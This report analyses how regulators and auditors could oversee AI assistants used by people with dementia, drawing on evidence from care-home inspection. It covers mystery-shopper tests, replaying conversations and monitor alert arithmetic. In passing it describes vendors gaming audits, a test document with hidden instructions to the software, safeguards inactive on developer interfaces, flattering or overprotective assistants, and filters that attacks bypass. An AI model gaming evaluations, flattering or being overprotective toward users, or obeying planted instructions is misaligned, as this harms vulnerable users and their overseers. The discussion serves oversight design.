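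England's Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, by contrast, investigates complaints about care after the home has had a chance to respond, so people must first complain to the home itself. The nearest English equivalents of the American volunteers work with Healthwatch, a network of local bodies that represent patients and care users. They can enter care homes that receive public money, watch what happens and publish a report, but they cannot demand changes. In 2025 the government announced plans to abolish the network. The CQC also takes "Experts by Experience", people who have used care services or looked after someone who did, on some inspections to talk to residents and families.

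### Whether ratings reflect residents' lives

Colin will probably look up a home's rating before he visits. *A cross-sectional study exploring the relationship between regulator quality ratings* (Towers, Palmer and colleagues, 2019) tested whether residents have better lives in homes with better ratings. It covered 293 residents of 34 homes in South East England, about half of whom had dementia. Researchers spent two to four days in each home, observing residents and interviewing staff, available relatives and those residents who could take part. They scored eight parts of each resident's life, including food, safety, company and control over the day. They combined these into a single score, where 1 is ideal and 0 is a state the public considers no better than being dead.

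After the researchers allowed for dementia, communication difficulties and other differences, residents of homes rated good or outstanding scored 0.07 higher on quality of life than residents of homes that required improvement. The difference was 9.5% of the average score (95% confidence interval 3.3% to 15.8%). These ratings matched quality of life in both residential and nursing homes, whereas ratings under an earlier regulator had matched it only in residential homes.

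The difference between the better-rated homes and the others is real but small compared with the differences among residents. Residents' scores ranged from 0.35 to 1.00 in the better-rated homes and from 0.31 to 1.00 in the others, so Colin cannot use a rating to predict how his mother would fare. Even the better-rated homes did worse on company, activities and control over daily life than on food and cleanliness.

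Only 29% of the invited homes took part, and the worst homes are missing. The one home rated inadequate that joined was reinspected during the study and got a better rating. Ratings are also public, so the researchers could have known a home's rating when they scored its residents.

A later project, MiCareHQ, added 182 residents. *Care home residents' quality of life and its association with CQC ratings* (Towers, Smith and colleagues, 2021) combined them with the original 293 and again found that residents of better-rated homes had a better quality of life. Among the most dependent residents, average quality of life was 12% higher in homes rated good or outstanding. Most of the data came from the first study, so this does not independently confirm the earlier result. The finding still matters for people like Maureen, because the residents who gained most from a good home were the ones least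 able to choose or complain. Only about one in five MiCareHQ residents could answer the project's new questions about pain, anxiety and low mood without help, according to a summary by the NIHR, the public body that funded the research.

The evidence doesn't fully support the NIHR's conclusion that the public can use the ratings with confidence, because researchers visited every home in the 2019 study within two years of its inspection. By July 2024, the average CQC rating across all kinds of service was almost four years old, and a home can change its owner, manager and most of its staff in that time.

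An overall rating can also be based on older evidence than its date suggests. If inspectors look at only two of the five questions, the CQC carries forward the previous grades for the other three and puts the new date on the overall rating. DHSC gives the example of Wythenshawe Hospital, whose overall rating dated from 2023 although three of its five grades were from 2019.

### Whether inspection improves care

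Inspection can produce accurate ratings without improving care. To measure its effect, researchers need to compare similar services with and without an inspection. Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, searched for such comparisons up to June 2015 for its 2016 review, *Can third-party inspections of whether healthcare organisations are fulfilling mandatory standards improve*. It found only two, both in hospitals, and rated the certainty of their evidence as very low.

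One was a randomised trial of 20 public hospitals in South Africa. Compliance with the inspectors' standards rose from 48% to 78% in the inspected hospitals and stayed at 43% in the others. But the median improvement across eight separate indicators of the quality of care was only 2.4%. The hospitals may have set up better systems that had not yet had time to help patients, or they may mainly have learned what inspectors wanted to see.

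The other study followed infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, in English hospitals. Infections were already falling before the inspections began, and they did not fall faster afterwards. The health service was also trying several other ways to control infection at the time.

The first major evaluation of the Care Quality Commission's (CQC's) current approach to inspection and rating ran from 2015 to 2018. Researchers from Manchester and the King's Fund, a health think tank, interviewed 170 people, including CQC staff, care providers and patient groups. *Impact of the Care Quality Commission on provider performance* describes eight ways in which regulation can change a service. Some start before an inspector arrives, because managers expecting the inspection fix problems. Others depend on informal conversations, or on outside bodies that step in after a bad report.

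The interviews produced examples of all eight, but the effects on measured performance were small and mixed. Those measurements covered emergency departments, maternity units and GP prescribing, so they are weak evidence about care homes. One reason inspection might work less well in care homes is that a hospital has a team that can respond to a critical report, while a small care home may have only its manager. Ruth Robertson, one of the evaluators, makes this point in Alliance Manchester Business School's *CQC inspection regime having an impact but there is room for improvement*.

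Allen, Walshe and colleagues (2024), in *Association between regulator inspection and ratings on primary care prescribing*, followed four measures of prescribing at 6,771 GP practices, such as how often doctors chose the safer anti-inflammatory drugs. Practices had their first inspections at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had just been inspected with those still waiting.

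Practices that later got better ratings had already been prescribing better before inspections began, which suggests that inspectors detected a real difference between practices. But prescribing did not change overall in the six months after an inspection. Practices with poor ratings improved a little, while those rated good or outstanding got slightly worse, and both trends continued in the longer term. A good rating may have made some doctors complacent. Some of the convergence could also be chance, since practices with unusually good or bad figures tend to move back towards the average even without an inspection.

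### What inspectors miss

American federal inspectors sometimes repeat a state's inspection of a care home within about two months to see what the state team missed. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office analysed the repeat inspections from 2002 to 2007. In about 15% of them, the state team had missed at least one deficiency that caused actual harm or put residents in immediate jeopardy. In about 70%, it had missed a less serious deficiency that could still have caused more than minimal harm.

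The results varied widely between states. In nine states, at least a quarter of the repeat surveys found a serious deficiency that the state had missed, while in seven states none did. When the GAO later questioned inspectors and their managers, it linked missed or understated problems to inexperience and staff shortages, among other causes. These figures are old, and the government has since redesigned the survey, but using a second team to estimate the first team's error rate is a good method. However, neither team would catch a carer who is rough only when alone with a resident.

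Inspectors also cannot assume that a home has fixed the problems they found. In 2019 the inspector general of the US health department examined how nine state agencies had followed up 700 deficiencies. Seven of the agencies could not show that they had checked whether the home had fixed the problem, in 326 cases altogether. For less serious problems, some agencies had accepted the home's written plan as proof of correction.

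There is little evidence that unannounced visits find more failings than announced ones, even though they seem an obvious way to see normal care. In a trial published in 2017, Lars Ehlers and colleagues randomly assigned Danish hospitals to announced or unannounced visits, and inspectors found about as many failings either way. Much of what the inspectors checked, such as whether a hospital had followed its own procedures, would have been hard to fix in a few weeks. But a care home with advance notice could more easily bring in extra staff for the day.

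Staff may behave differently once inspectors are in the building, even when the visit is unannounced. Michael Barnett and colleagues studied unannounced inspections at 1,984 American hospitals. Among Medicare patients admitted during an inspection week, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the three weeks before or after. The difference is small, but it suggests that staff took more care during inspections. If the same happens in care homes, inspectors see slightly better care than residents usually get. A two-day visit every four years also covers only one day in 730.

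### Too few inspections

In May 2024 the government asked Penelope Dash, a doctor who chaired a regional health board in London, to review how well the CQC was working. The data that DHSC assembled for her cover all the services that the CQC rates. The CQC carried out 15,757 inspections that led to a rating in 2019. It suspended routine inspections when the pandemic began, and the total was still only 6,734 in 2023. By July 2024, 3,537 services rated as requiring improvement and 268 rated inadequate were still waiting for another inspection.

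Changes at the CQC were also a cause, alongside the pandemic. The regulator had reorganised its staff, moved every kind of service to a single assessment framework and built a new computer system. A review published in October 2024 (CQC, 2024) concluded that all three changes had failed to deliver their intended benefits, and that the CQC could no longer fulfil its primary purpose.

Inspections have since picked up. The CQC aimed to complete 9,000 assessments between April 2025 and September 2026, and a CQC newsletter in summer 2026 reported that it had passed the target early. According to the CQC's *How we are working to rebuild good regulation*, 5,013 of the 9,000 were to be in adult social care. At that rate, the CQC would need nearly nine years to visit each of the 29,301 social care services it regulated in 2024. In practice, it would visit some more often and others less often.

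The backlog in care homes is still large. Eichler (2026) reports in *Five thousand care homes uninspected for five years, analysis reveals* that on 1 March 2026, 5,429 of England's 13,475 care homes had gone five years without a full inspection. The share was 29% in London and 87% in Windsor and Maidenhead. Kevin Groombridge, who compiled the figures, runs Care Inspections UK, a company that carries out inspections, so he has an interest in making the CQC look inadequate. Some of the homes may have had a shorter inspection covering one or two questions. The CQC replied that it monitors services between visits and concentrates on those with the highest risk.

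That reply depends on the CQC's ability to tell which homes are risky without visiting them, and its record is poor. The evaluation by The King's Fund and Manchester found little or no correlation between the data the CQC had used to choose whom to inspect and the ratings that GP practices and hospital trusts then received. The Care Home Environment's *CQC to introduce 'Return to Good' assessments for care homes* describes a newer scheme, with a narrower assessment for services where the data suggest that an old good rating still holds. The new data may be better, and a narrow visit is better than none, but the CQC should also fully inspect a random sample of these homes to find out how often the data are wrong.

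Other changes follow the evaluation's advice more closely. The evaluators found that relationships with inspectors strongly affect what inspection achieves, and the CQC is now giving each social care service a named contact, after testing the idea with about 1,500 services. Familiarity can make a regulator lenient, but the named contact will not necessarily carry out the inspection, which helps reduce that risk. The CQC is also replacing its single framework with separate ones for different sectors. CQC's *Our March update* (2026) announced four drafts. Pilots are planned from June to October, according to the Family Action Adults Handbook's *Service Assessment (Single Assessment Framework)*.

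Fixed deadlines have not prevented backlogs in the United States. In August 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported that 86% of nursing homes in Alabama and 56% in Virginia had gone at least two years without a standard inspection, although the federal limit is 15 months. Virginia has struggled to fill inspectors' posts, and its then governor had issued an executive order on nursing-home oversight a year earlier. Some of these homes will have had visits after complaints, but their star ratings may rest largely on inspections done when they had different managers and residents.

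### Why inspect at all

Inspection may benefit homes even though the evidence that it does is weak. England and the United States inspect every home eventually, so researchers have no group of homes that never expect a visit. A home may keep its medicine cupboard locked for years because an inspector might come, and a comparison of the months before and after a visit would miss that effect. Comparing visited and unvisited homes now would mislead, because regulators tend to put off the homes they consider safe. The present backlogs could allow a fairer comparison if regulators chose at random which of the lower-risk homes to visit first.

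However, deterrence probably has less effect than one might expect. In the early 1990s, Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite asked the heads of 410 Australian nursing homes how likely they were to be caught breaking the rules and how severely they would be punished. Those who expected detection and punishment complied little better than the rest. Inspectors who treated managers with respect while making their disapproval clear got better results than those who were tolerant or contemptuous.

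Closing the worst homes can be justified even if average quality does not change. In one example from the evaluation by The King's Fund and Manchester, the CQC inspected and closed a GP practice. Other local organisations had known about the problem but lacked the evidence or the power to deal with it. Regulators can also close care homes, which relatives, doctors and ombudsmen cannot do, but they have reason to do so sparingly. Closure can harm residents too, since moving is hard on someone with dementia.

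Inspection also creates a public record. Some relatives told the evaluators that they had read a home's report before choosing it, but in maternity care an inadequate rating made little measurable difference to how many women used a unit. Families often have to choose a care home within days of a hospital stay, from the few with a free room, so they may not be much freer than maternity patients to act on a rating. Reports still give journalists, councils and lawyers evidence about a home that the home did not write itself.

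The most serious criticism of inspection is that it rewards paperwork. John Braithwaite, Toni Makkai and Valerie Braithwaite, who studied nursing-home regulation in Australia, England and the United States over two decades, call this ritualism, which means following the approved procedure while losing sight of its purpose. A home might hold a weekly activity session because inspectors look for one on the timetable, then wheel in six sleeping residents and record that all six attended. Regulators can be ritualistic too, as the agencies were when they accepted a written plan as proof that a home had corrected a problem.

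Detailed rules seem to make inspections less consistent. In the early 1990s, American inspectors worked with more than 500 specific requirements, while Australian inspectors had 31 broad standards for residents' lives, such as privacy and dignity. John and Valerie Braithwaite found that the Australian inspections produced more consistent results, partly because no American team could check everything, so different teams looked at different things.

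The CQC's recent plans for care homes could allow the same problem. According to DHSC, under the single framework the CQC did not plan to prioritise evidence about outcomes for any of its standards on whether a home is caring, responsive or well led. Inspectors could still use their own observations and residents' accounts, but it is hard to get an account from someone with severe dementia.

Yet the "well-led" grade, which sounds most like a judgement of paperwork, may be the most useful one for such residents. In *Regulator Quality Ratings and Care Home Residents' Quality of Life*, Towers, Vadean and colleagues (2020) broke the overall rating into its parts. They found that the "well-led" grade was particularly closely linked to quality of life for residents with the greatest needs, whereas the "caring" grade mattered more for those with fewer needs. A well-run home probably keeps its staff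 longer and trains them better, which matters to a resident who cannot ask for a drink and depends on her carer to know when she is thirsty.

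## How regulators and independent auditors could inspect an assistant

An inspector of AI assistants can take the resident's place and see how the assistant behaves, whereas a care-home inspector cannot see how a carer behaves when alone with a resident. She can buy the product Maureen uses, set it up in a spare flat and talk to it for a month. Any fault she finds in the product itself probably affects every home that runs the same version. This test would not reveal an out-of-date note in Maureen's own settings, so the inspector also needs to see real conversations and the vendor's records.

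### Testers who pose as impaired users

A regulator could test an assistant with mystery shoppers, as shops test their staff. One tester, playing somebody with Maureen's difficulties, confirms at seven o'clock that she has taken her evening tablet, then asks about it again at eight and insists that she hasn't. Another says he has had a stroke and is confused, then asks whether the assistant is a real woman. Each should repeat the conversation perhaps 20 times in different words, because the quality of the assistant's answers may vary. A third tester should make similar requests as a customer with a good memory, to check whether the assistant is overprotective, for example by making her ring her son before she can move a reminder.

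This method suits harms that happen in conversation and leave no trace in anyone else's records. It is poor at detecting slow harms, since a tester would have to play the user for months to learn whether the assistant displaces the user's friends. Actors may also play dementia too neatly, forgetting only what the script tells them to forget. Software can play the user more cheaply, but the simulated users in Bentley and colleagues' study often failed to behave as instructed. People with dementia could help write the scripts and point out the actors' mistakes without talking to a product that may harm them.

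A vendor can prepare for an inspection honestly, by hiring its own testers and fixing what they find, or it can cheat as Volkswagen did, with software that recognised an emissions test and cut the car's exhaust fumes until the test was over. An inspector who opens a new account with no contacts and asks about a double dose on the first evening would be easy to spot. Inspectors therefore need ordinary phones, home internet connections, and accounts already used for a few weeks of everyday conversation.

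### Testing the product that people use

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots on practical questions about voting. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reports for NPR that 14% of the answers given in October were wrong or out of date. The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

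Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its interface for software developers. The non-profit said it had got comparable results on the web version. Using the developer interface may therefore have made little difference to the result, but it gave Anthropic a reason to dispute it.

The testers could have anticipated this objection. In February 2024 the AI Democracy Projects published a similar test, also run through developer interfaces, and Bloomberg's *AI chatbots not ready for election prime time, study shows* (2024) noted that such tests do not exactly match what consumers see. According to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, Meta protested that the model tested was meant for developers. When Meta put the same questions to its public product, most replies directed users to official sources. Proof News' *Leading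 AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that Anthropic was putting its election safeguards into the Claude chatbot first and hoped to improve the developer version later.

Different ways of accessing the same model can have different safeguards for a long time. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes an 11-month period when Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors.

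Vendors' own tests can also mislead. Anthropic put more than 600 questions about the midterms to two Claude models, which searched the web 92% and 95% of the time. These rates measure how often the models looked for current information, but the models could still have misread what they found.

An inspector should use the app, speaker or tablet as a family receives it, with default settings and memory switched on. If the users have dementia, she should also test voice mode, where OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature did not yet work in September 2026. The developer interface is still useful for asking thousands of questions, if she repeats a sample on the real product and reports the two sets of results separately.

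### Replaying real conversations

Testers have to invent their conversations, but auditors could get real ones by asking users or their representatives to share past sessions. The auditors could remove the names and addresses, then feed the sessions to the current version of the assistant to see what it says next. Any purchases or calls the assistant made would go to a dummy shop or a dummy telephone.

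Replaying recorded conversations can expose faults that nobody would think to script, such as a bad response to a half-finished sentence about a tablet. If the auditors also load the user's saved memories, they may find faults specific to that user. But once the new version of the assistant gives a different answer, the user's next recorded line may make no sense, so replay mostly tests one reply at a time. Anonymising the conversations can also remove the details that trigger a fault. If an auditor changes "my brother Arthur, who died in 2011" to "a relative", the assistant may never make the mistake of assuming Arthur is alive.

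Consent limits the sample too. It is best for users to consent in advance, while they can still make that decision. Once they can't, somebody else may have to decide for them, and a son who is stealing from his mother has a strong reason to refuse. Families who agree probably pay more attention than most. Nobody would have submitted Wongbandue's chat, because nobody else knew about it.

Auditors should collect sessions from the logs that families export, because a vendor that chooses the sessions can pick ones in which the assistant behaved well. The vendor could also train its model on sessions it has seen, so the auditors should keep some of the collection secret and replace the rest regularly.

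### Reading the vendor's incident records

Inspectors could also read a vendor's records of complaints, refunds, classifier alerts and failed emergency calls, and of how staff responded to each. These records can show harm to real people and how quickly the company acted. For example, if the first complaint about the assistant's advice on water tablets arrived in March and the correction went out in June, the inspector can ask what caused the delay.

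The records leave out any harm that nobody noticed or that the vendor chose not to write down. A vendor without a complaints button could look excellent, just as nursing homes that did not report falls did. A vendor could also prepare for an inspection by defining "incident" narrowly or closing awkward complaints as user error.

An inspector can check a vendor's complaint record by planting complaints. Over the months before an inspection, 20 testers could each report a problem, some by voice and some through a relative. The inspector would then count how many of these complaints are in the record and see how staff classified them. If only 12 of the 20 are there, the vendor's complaint total for the year is probably too low.

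### Retesting after an update

An assistant may change substantially within months of passing an audit. Auditors can detect a sudden change by asking the old and new versions the same questions, as long as the questions cover what changed. OpenAI's test results looked good before it released the flattering GPT-4o update, but those tests did not specifically measure flattery.

In *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care*, Medda and Gong (2026) offer a possible model for a short retest. They designed software to coordinate care at home and tested it on 18 cases, including withdrawn consent, outdated information, and a document with hidden instructions to the software. In another case, a message arrives twice, and the software must act on it only once. The software must also not treat a missing pill-dispenser entry as proof of a missed dose. It passed all 18 cases, while one simpler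 design passed two and another passed one.

Medda and Gong wrote the cases and the system and used no patient data, so the perfect score does not show that anyone would get better care. But a regulator could run a similar set of cases after every update. It would need to keep some cases secret, since a vendor could otherwise train its model to pass them and neglect everything else. The vendor would also have to announce changes to the memory feature, safety filters and standing instructions, because any of these can alter the assistant's behaviour while the underlying model stays the same.

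### The Gujarat experiment

Regulators have too few inspectors, so private auditors would probably do much of this work. Auditors would have a reason to be lenient if the vendor chose and paid them. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy for the same problem in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute had been required to hire an auditor, who measured their air and water pollution during three visits a year and reported to the state regulator. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 to do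 properly, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, a randomly chosen half of the plants had a new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
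- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Across all the pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

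The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from more honest firms signing up. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors put 39% of particle readings just below the limit, but only 14% of back-checks fell there.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers had pollution measured at all the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mostly because of cleaner water. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This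 fits how the regulator punished plants, since it usually threatened to close plants that exceeded a limit more than tenfold, or cut off their power, but seldom did so to plants just over a limit.

The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They tentatively estimated the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They also warn that auditors and back-checkers might learn to collude over a longer period.

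### What would carry over to AI

Central payment of auditors would be the easiest part to copy. A regulator could charge vendors a levy and use it to pay auditors a fixed fee that covers the cost of the work.

Assigning auditors at random would be harder for AI assistants than it was in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms. A handful of companies supply most AI assistants, and few auditors can examine them. Some of those auditors may want other work from the same companies. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. For an AI vendor, three years might be reasonable, after which the regulator would choose the next auditor.

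Back-checks could be cheaper for software, because a second team can repeat one in five tests the same afternoon. The vendor would have to keep the audited version available, or an update could change the results and make an honest auditor look careless. The regulator could also plant a fault to test the auditor, which would be unacceptable with toxic waste. For example, it could have the duplicate-purchase check switched off in a test copy and see whether the auditor reports the problem.

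The accuracy bonus suits only some questions. Two engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers, but the judge models' ratings of empathy in the Keemans' study agreed poorly. Paying auditors to match a second opinion on flattery could teach them to guess what the second auditor will say. It would be safer to pay for accuracy on things people can count, such as blocked payments and false claims to be human.

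Penalties matter as much as honest reports. In the year before the experiment, about one in ten plants had their electricity or water cut off. If no authority can impose a comparable penalty on a vendor, a truthful audit may change very little.

### Proposals for independent AI audits

Proposals from 2025 and 2026 differ over who chooses the auditor and what the auditor may see. In March 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed letting almost any outside researcher test AI products. Vendors would promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith, and a shared system would send reports of flaws to every company affected. The legal promise would help a researcher who poses as a user with dementia and worries about breaking the vendor's terms. But volunteers test whatever interests them, and they cannot see the vendor's records.

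A California bill from the same year, SB 813, would have let the state license private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries. The bill did not pass that year. Developers could have chosen their certifier, so they would have had a strong incentive to find a lenient one. Without back-checks, the result might have looked a lot like the old system in Gujarat.

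The EU's voluntary code of practice for the most capable models, published in July 2025, calls for companies to bring in independent evaluators in many cases. But it covers manipulation as a danger to society at large, alongside weapons and cyberattacks, so it might not apply to an assistant that misleads a few thousand people with dementia.

In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues went further on access, proposing four levels of assurance for leading AI companies. These range from a short audit to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Auditors would see confidential information, which they would need to examine incident records. However, an auditor could approve the company that built a model without looking at the dementia companion that a smaller firm built on that model.

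For impaired users, it would make sense to combine the access Brundage and colleagues want with Gujarat's way of choosing and paying auditors. The protection Longpre proposes for outside testers would add a check on the auditors.

### What European and American law covers

The EU has the broadest rule. Article 5 of its AI Act bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, if they materially distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban covers an impaired adult using a general assistant, and regulators do not have to prove that the vendor intended the distortion. It has applied since February 2025, and the July 2026 amendments that delayed the logging duties left it in force. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

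Proving a breach could still be hard. A persona that invites a confused man to its flat might well qualify. An assistant that tells Maureen the wrong time to take her tablet, or orders four bags of cat food by mistake, probably would not, because a mistake does not necessarily exploit anything and the extra cat food is not significant harm.

American states have concentrated on companion chatbots, roughly those that can keep up a human-like relationship. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026, and other states have followed. Both laws require companies to have a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide. They protect adults but give no extra protection to those with a cognitive impairment. Their definitions may include a general assistant that remembers its users and chats about their feelings.

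California requires a company to tell adults that they are talking to an AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, so the rule may not cover an impaired user who is misled when a reasonable person would not be. New York requires a notice at the start and then every three hours, but Wongbandue's chat already had a notice at the top. An early version of California's bill required third-party audits, but legislators removed the requirement. These laws may not last, because a December 2025 presidential order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

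The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has much stronger powers, but only over medical devices. The 2016 Act that introduced electronic visit verification also excluded from that category software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. Another exclusion covers some software that advises clinicians, but not software that advises patients. The FDA revised its guidance on both exclusions in January 2026, making it easier for companies to stay outside the rules.

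Whether the FDA reviews an assistant depends largely on what the vendor says it is for. A companion sold to ease loneliness would probably count as a wellness product, while the same companion sold to treat dementia would probably count as a medical device. The FDA usually won't review a general assistant that nobody markets for medical use, even if a user asks it about her blood thinner every day.

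### Britain's plans for AI in health care

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, set up an independent commission on AI in September 2025. The Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and reported a year later. According to the press release *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), new AI models should start under close supervision, like learner drivers, and receive fuller authorisation after performing safely. The Commission also wants products to be monitored throughout their lives and the public to be able to look up safety problems with a particular device.

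HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes further proposals for fines, more regular performance reports and a way to authorise planned updates. In the foreword to the full report, MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), the chairs write that they considered how every recommendation would affect everyone, not just the majority. Regulators who do the same will need separate results for impaired users.

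The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, in the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026), but this did not itself change the law. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) reports that the MHRA also opened applications for a new phase of AI Airlock, its programme for testing ways to regulate medical AI. This phase will focus on monitoring products after they go on sale.

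Whether these changes will reach Maureen's assistant depends on the definition of a medical device, which the Commission wants to clarify. At present, as in the United States, a product's status depends largely on the purpose its manufacturer claims. Many makers of medical software also place their own products in the lowest-risk class, and the Commission thinks some of these products need more than self-registration before use. A general assistant that Colin bought in a supermarket is probably not a medical device. The CQC could ask a care home how it uses such an assistant, but does not regulate the vendor.

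Until the rules change, ordinary consumer law may offer Maureen more protection. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for unfair commercial practices, and the law takes account of consumers who are vulnerable because of their age or health. The Authority could act if the assistant talked her into a subscription, but probably not if it gave her wrong advice about her tablets.

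## Which forms of oversight work for millions of users

Stronger powers would help a regulator punish a vendor for bad advice about tablets, but somebody first has to find that advice among millions of conversations. Software can read every conversation and raise alerts, reviewers can read a random sample, and inspectors can visit homes. Simple arithmetic shows which of these methods still work as the number of users grows.

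### Alerts from a million users

Suppose a vendor has one million users like Maureen, each with one session a day, and one session in 10,000 does harm. A monitor (a program that reads every session) catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These figures are illustrative, since nobody seems to have published real ones for users with dementia.

On an average day, 100 sessions are harmful and 999,900 are harmless. The monitor flags:

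0.90 × 100 = 90 harmful sessions

0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 harmless sessions

That makes 10,089 alerts a day, of which one in 112 is real. Checking them at five minutes each takes about 840 hours. If a full-time reviewer works 1,500 hours a year, the vendor needs about 205 reviewers, who spend 99% of their time on false alarms.

If harm were ten times as common, the monitor would raise 10,890 alerts a day, and one in 12 would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% instead would also make one alert in 12 real, but reviewers would have only 1,090 alerts a day to check. A vendor short of reviewers therefore gains most by reducing false alarms.

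An estimate of one harmful session in 10,000 may be too low. In about five of every 10,000 Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and in about two they found signs that the user had acted against their own values. They consider these figures lower bounds because people who come to regret an assistant's advice may never return to say so. Most of those users were probably unimpaired, and the figures don't cover unwanted purchases or missed emergencies.

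False-alarm rates from actual use are harder to find. Fortune (2025) reports that Gaggle, a company that monitors pupils' school accounts, sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 set off by homework. That leaves about one real alert in three, which is far better than one in 112. But the district could judge only the alerts it received, so these figures don't show how much Gaggle missed.

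### Sending the alerts to families

The vendor could save the cost of 205 reviewers by sending every alert to the user's family. Each family would get about 3.7 alerts a year, which is less than 20 minutes' work. A family would get a real alert about once every 30 years.

Maureen is 78, so Colin would probably never see a real alert. Opening about 11 false ones in three years would be little work, but it would give him no reason to trust the alerts, and he might well ignore the next one.

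Harm is unlikely to be spread evenly, so alerts would be more reliable for some families than for others. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with vulnerable or dependent users were more likely to show signs of risk. If 1% of users suffered half of the harm, their families would each get about 1.6 real alerts and 3.7 false ones a year. Nearly one alert in three would be real, often enough for a family to take them seriously. Sending alerts straight from the monitor may therefore suit a user who has just lost money to a fraudster, but not a million households at once.

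### Adding a second screening stage

A slower, more careful model could reread the flagged sessions before anyone gets an alert. Suppose it keeps 90% of the harmful ones and dismisses 95% of the harmless ones.

| | One stage | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts a day | 10,089 | 581 |
| Real alerts a day | 90 | 81 |
| Harmful sessions missed a day | 10 | 19 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 1 in 112 | 1 in 7 |
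| Time to check them | 840 hours a day | 48 hours a day |
| Full-time reviewers | 205 | 12 |
| Alerts to each family | 3.7 a year | One every 5 years |
| Real alerts to each family | One every 30 years | One every 34 years |

The vendor could now afford to have a person check every alert before it reaches the family, as OpenAI does for Trusted Contact. OpenAI aims to finish each check within an hour. To meet that target day and night, the vendor in this example would need an average of 35 people on duty with one stage, but only two with both. Colin would then get very few false alarms, and he would have good reason to ring his mother at once if an alert came.

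The second stage also misses nine more harmful sessions a day, or about 3,300 a year. Those misses may be acceptable for duplicate shopping orders, but not for chest pain. In a possible emergency, the vendor should act on the first flag and accept the false alarms.

The saving also depends on the second model not repeating the first one's mistakes. If both models wrongly flagged many of the same harmless sessions, such as one in which Maureen retells the plot of a murder mystery, the second model might dismiss only half of the false alarms. The vendor would then need about 103 reviewers instead of 12. Judge models often make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies.

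Two-stage screening is already common. Sharma and colleagues used a small model to discard irrelevant conversations, and it kept almost 90% of the relevant ones. In areas such as self-harm, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first and then a model that reasons about the content. In some recent launches, this reasoning used up to 16% of the total computing power.

Later stages cannot catch a harm that the first stage does not pass on. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tested this with attacks on websites. In one set-up, a low-compute filter sent an AI model only the 20% of requests it rated most unusual. The two together caught 73% of a set of recent attacks, whereas the AI model alone caught 98%. They caught only 29% of the attacks that bypass a login, because the filter did not rate most of them as unusual. A low-compute filter could miss polite advice to stop taking a water tablet in the same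 way.

Computing costs do little to justify filtering so heavily. According to *Escalate or Close*, screening ten million short requests a day with the cheaper of two AI models would cost about $93,000 a year. At that price, screening one 30,000-character session a day (roughly half an hour of talk) would cost about 28 cents per user per year. A vendor can therefore have software read every session, though it cannot hire enough people to check every flag from a poor monitor.

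### Finding a shared fault by reading a sample

A monitor finds only the kinds of harm it was built to recognise. To find others, somebody can read sessions chosen at random. If a shared fault appears in a fraction p of sessions, the chance that n random sessions contain no example of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one example, that figure has to fall to 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

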